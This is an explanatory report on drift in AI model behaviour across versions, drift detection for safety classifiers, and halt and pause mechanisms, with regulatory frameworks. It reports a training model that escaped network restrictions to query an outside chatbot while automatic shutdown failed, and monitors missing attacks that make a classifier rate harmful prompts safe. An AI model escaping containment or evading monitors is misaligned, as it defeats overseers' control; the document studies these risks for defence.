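Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how much test results change between versions of a model. They tested three successive versions in each of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one version to the next, scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

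For a developer who can accept a change of 5 points, M/r is therefore 5/8 of a release, so an old result is out of date before the next version. The time between versions ranged from zero to nine months, so fixed dates are a poor way to schedule tests. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every materially new release and do not propose a fixed interval. The rate also varies between developers. Published scores moved by 3.7 points per release for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen.

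One of the eight steps compares two sizes of Yi-1.5 released in the same month, so it doesn't really show change over time. Leaving it out lowers the average only to 7.9 points. A bigger limitation is that all the models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests are modified versions of the originals. The 8-point average is therefore not an estimate for large commercial chatbots.

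A provider can also update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The study found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

Dated versions, which providers promise not to alter, seem steadier. Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, gave 164 programming tasks to one dated version of GPT-5.4 in April and May 2026 and again in August. The outcome was the same on 97.6% of the tasks, better on one and worse on three. In a smaller check in June, the pass rate on 30 tasks rose from 63% to 77%, but Pereira had deliberately included many tasks that the model failed the first time. Some of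 those failures were probably bad luck, so the pass rate would tend to rise on a repeat even if the model had not changed. These tasks measure only programming, and safe behaviour might be steadier or less steady. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats even the date of a request as part of the system being measured, along with the model version and settings.

Small changes are hard to tell from noise. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be real. A tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

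Kaplan therefore calibrated a set of test questions the way a laboratory calibrates a scale. The questions tested whether a model seeks extra resources for itself, accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests. Two samples of answers from the same model showed no difference, as expected. To check whether known amounts of harmful training produced measurable changes, Kaplan further trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected changes of a few percentage points.

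In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, some changed clearly while the overall score did not, so a check that used only the overall score would have missed the change.

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of its training advice had been harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a safety check in its default setting and fail after an operator changes that setting. This would be a coverage failure, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

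The AI judge that grades the answers can be imperfect, because any mistakes it makes both before and after the change cancel out when the results are compared. It can still miss a change that affects only things it can't detect. Kaplan also caused all the drift deliberately, and a provider's ordinary updates may change a model in other ways.

### Watching for change during use

A developer can start a new check when a monitor shows that conditions have moved by some distance A, rather than on a fixed schedule. Conditions keep moving at rate r during the delay D, so the developer needs A + rD < M. In the hospital example, if the share of new patients grows by half a point a week, the developer can wait to start the check until they make up almost 8% of the total. If it grows by two points a week, the check has to start before they reach 2%, when the increase may be hard to distinguish from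 chance.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how quickly a monitor can detect a change in the prompts given to four classifiers that score them as safe or harmful. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of a new type, such as rephrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's rules). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. It calculated the share of each set at or below each possible score and raised an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares passed a threshold.

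In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without the change raised no alarm. The other runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. That is less than three seconds for a service with 1,000 prompts a minute, but four days for one with ten a day.

The monitor compares new scores with a fixed reference taken at the start, which helps it detect slow change. If it compared each week with the week before, a classifier's scores could move a long way in small steps without setting off an alarm. But a fixed reference also makes ordinary variety in traffic look like drift. When Leong fed one classifier a mixture of harmless traffic, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic corrects this.

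The main experiment was also fairly easy, because mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones completely and at once. In another test, the new prompts rose gradually over 50 steps to only part of the traffic. The monitor caught every stream when their final share was 30%, but only a third to just over half of the streams when it was 15%, depending on how Leong set the threshold. Comparing the two tests can't show whether gradual change is harder to detect, because the sudden changes were also much larger.

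A monitor that tracks scores cannot detect an attack that produces normal scores. Leong tested attacks that had made one classifier rate harmful prompts as safe, and that classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

Some monitors are language models, and they can stop working when conditions change. With a limit of 16 tokens per reply, three reasoning models returned no valid safety score for any of 100 prompts, because they used up the limit before answering. Software that converts an empty reply into a default score would hide this failure. One of the models, o3, gave valid scores for half of the harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed 117 for harmful prompts with an attack attached. An operator who tested the limit only on harmless prompts could therefore set it too low for harmful ones.

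Detecting a change does not repair the classifier. Leong also tested an adaptive layer based on conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of possible labels (safe, harmful or both) meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. Unlike the rule that corrects itself after each miss, this layer needs no newly labelled examples. After an alarm, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts and recalculates its threshold.

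The table shows how often the set included the right label after the change, first without this adjustment and then with it.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks | Rephrased harmful requests | Harmful requests with attack text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
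| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Coverage fell below 90% in eleven of the twelve cases, and the adjustment restored it in only one of them.

The weights come from a second, simple classifier that learns to tell old prompts from new ones. It works on embeddings with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred examples it can separate the two groups perfectly. Every old example is then classified as completely unlike the new prompts and gets the same minimum weight, so the weighting has no effect. This happened with every classifier except DeBERTa. The effective number of examples, a common diagnostic, was then at its maximum of 300, which is normally a good sign.

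Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage on known jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not try this on the other changes. The test was also harder than the method's theory allows for, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Reweighting harmless examples gives the layer no information about what scores harmful prompts should get.

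### Slowing down, stopping and falling back

Developers can control how fast they give a model new tools, permissions and users, though not how fast those users change the subject. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model runs in a sandbox. Employees then use it for their ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Finally, it goes to outside customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

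Each move to a new stage still changes conditions abruptly, but the earlier stages expose fewer people to a failure. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 10,000, 30,000 conversations among employees give a 95% chance that it happens at least once before release, though someone still has to notice it. Some members of the public will try to trick the model into causing harm, which employees rarely do, so the internal stage can't establish how the model behaves with attackers. OpenAI tests that separately for this reason.

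When something goes wrong, the developer needs to stop the model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system goes down.

Those 35 seconds do not include the time before the decision. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

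To compare these reaction times with an agent's speed, suppose the agent takes one action every five seconds. OpenAI has run as many as 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, so the last column shows a group of that size.

| Reaction | Time | Actions by one agent | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after a decision | 35 seconds | 7 | 70,000 |
| Alert after 15 minutes, acknowledgement after 3 more, then an immediate decision and halt | About 19 minutes | 223 | 2.2 million |
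| The September incident | About 2 hours 48 minutes | About 2,000 | 20 million |

When a halt works, detection takes most of the time, so cutting the halt's 35 seconds to zero would help much less than a faster alert. Press accounts of OpenAI's August 2026 plans differ on what must happen within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a process stops if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

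Halting cannot undo an action that takes a second, such as sending a message or publishing a file. The September model had sent its question before any alert. The developer has to block such harmful actions in advance. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers in two independent layers of its network.

A pause stops whatever it covers from drifting, so slow checks no longer matter. The right length depends on how long the checks and repairs take. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about an earlier pause in August, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that pacing should give a laboratory enough time to meet a safety bar instead of imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom was more cautious and said the effort's strength and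 duration would depend partly on market pressure.

Operators of a finished product can freeze its configuration, go back to an older version, or hand control to a human when conditions leave the tested range. A fallback works only if it is safe at the moment of the switch. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Switching back and forth can also cause problems, as the results on dwell time show, so an operator may need to keep the fallback in place for a minimum time after the alarm clears.

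These limits work alongside measures that act on the system's state, such as activation capping and monitors that review a whole run.

### What regulators and laboratories require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device, under a power Congress created in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and install each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain a diagnostic model every three months if each new version reaches an agreed accuracy. This shortens the delay D, but the plan does not control changes in the patients.

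The EU AI Act covers changes in surroundings more directly. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the law. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. As with the FDA's plans, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in the original assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but these reports come after the harm has happened. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to evaluate them and to reduce large-scale risks.

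Laboratories' own frameworks mostly tie new evaluations to a model's capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, added that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though the company was still working on a framework for this.

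Some laboratories have timed safety evaluations by how much their models have changed since the last one. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents. With a trigger based on compute, faster growth brings the next test sooner. But if compute grew sixfold during an evaluation, the result would already be out of date when the evaluation ended.

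In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to EU and Californian rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company also reconsiders its model reports at least every six months, and revises them after changes in capability or riskier connections to other systems.

These rules specify which changes need a check, or how long a developer may wait before the next one, but none of them limits the speed of change. An interval sets a speed limit only if someone also specifies the tolerance, M. With a review every six months, one month to act on it, and a tolerance of 5 points on a safety test, the score could safely move by at most 0.7 points a month.
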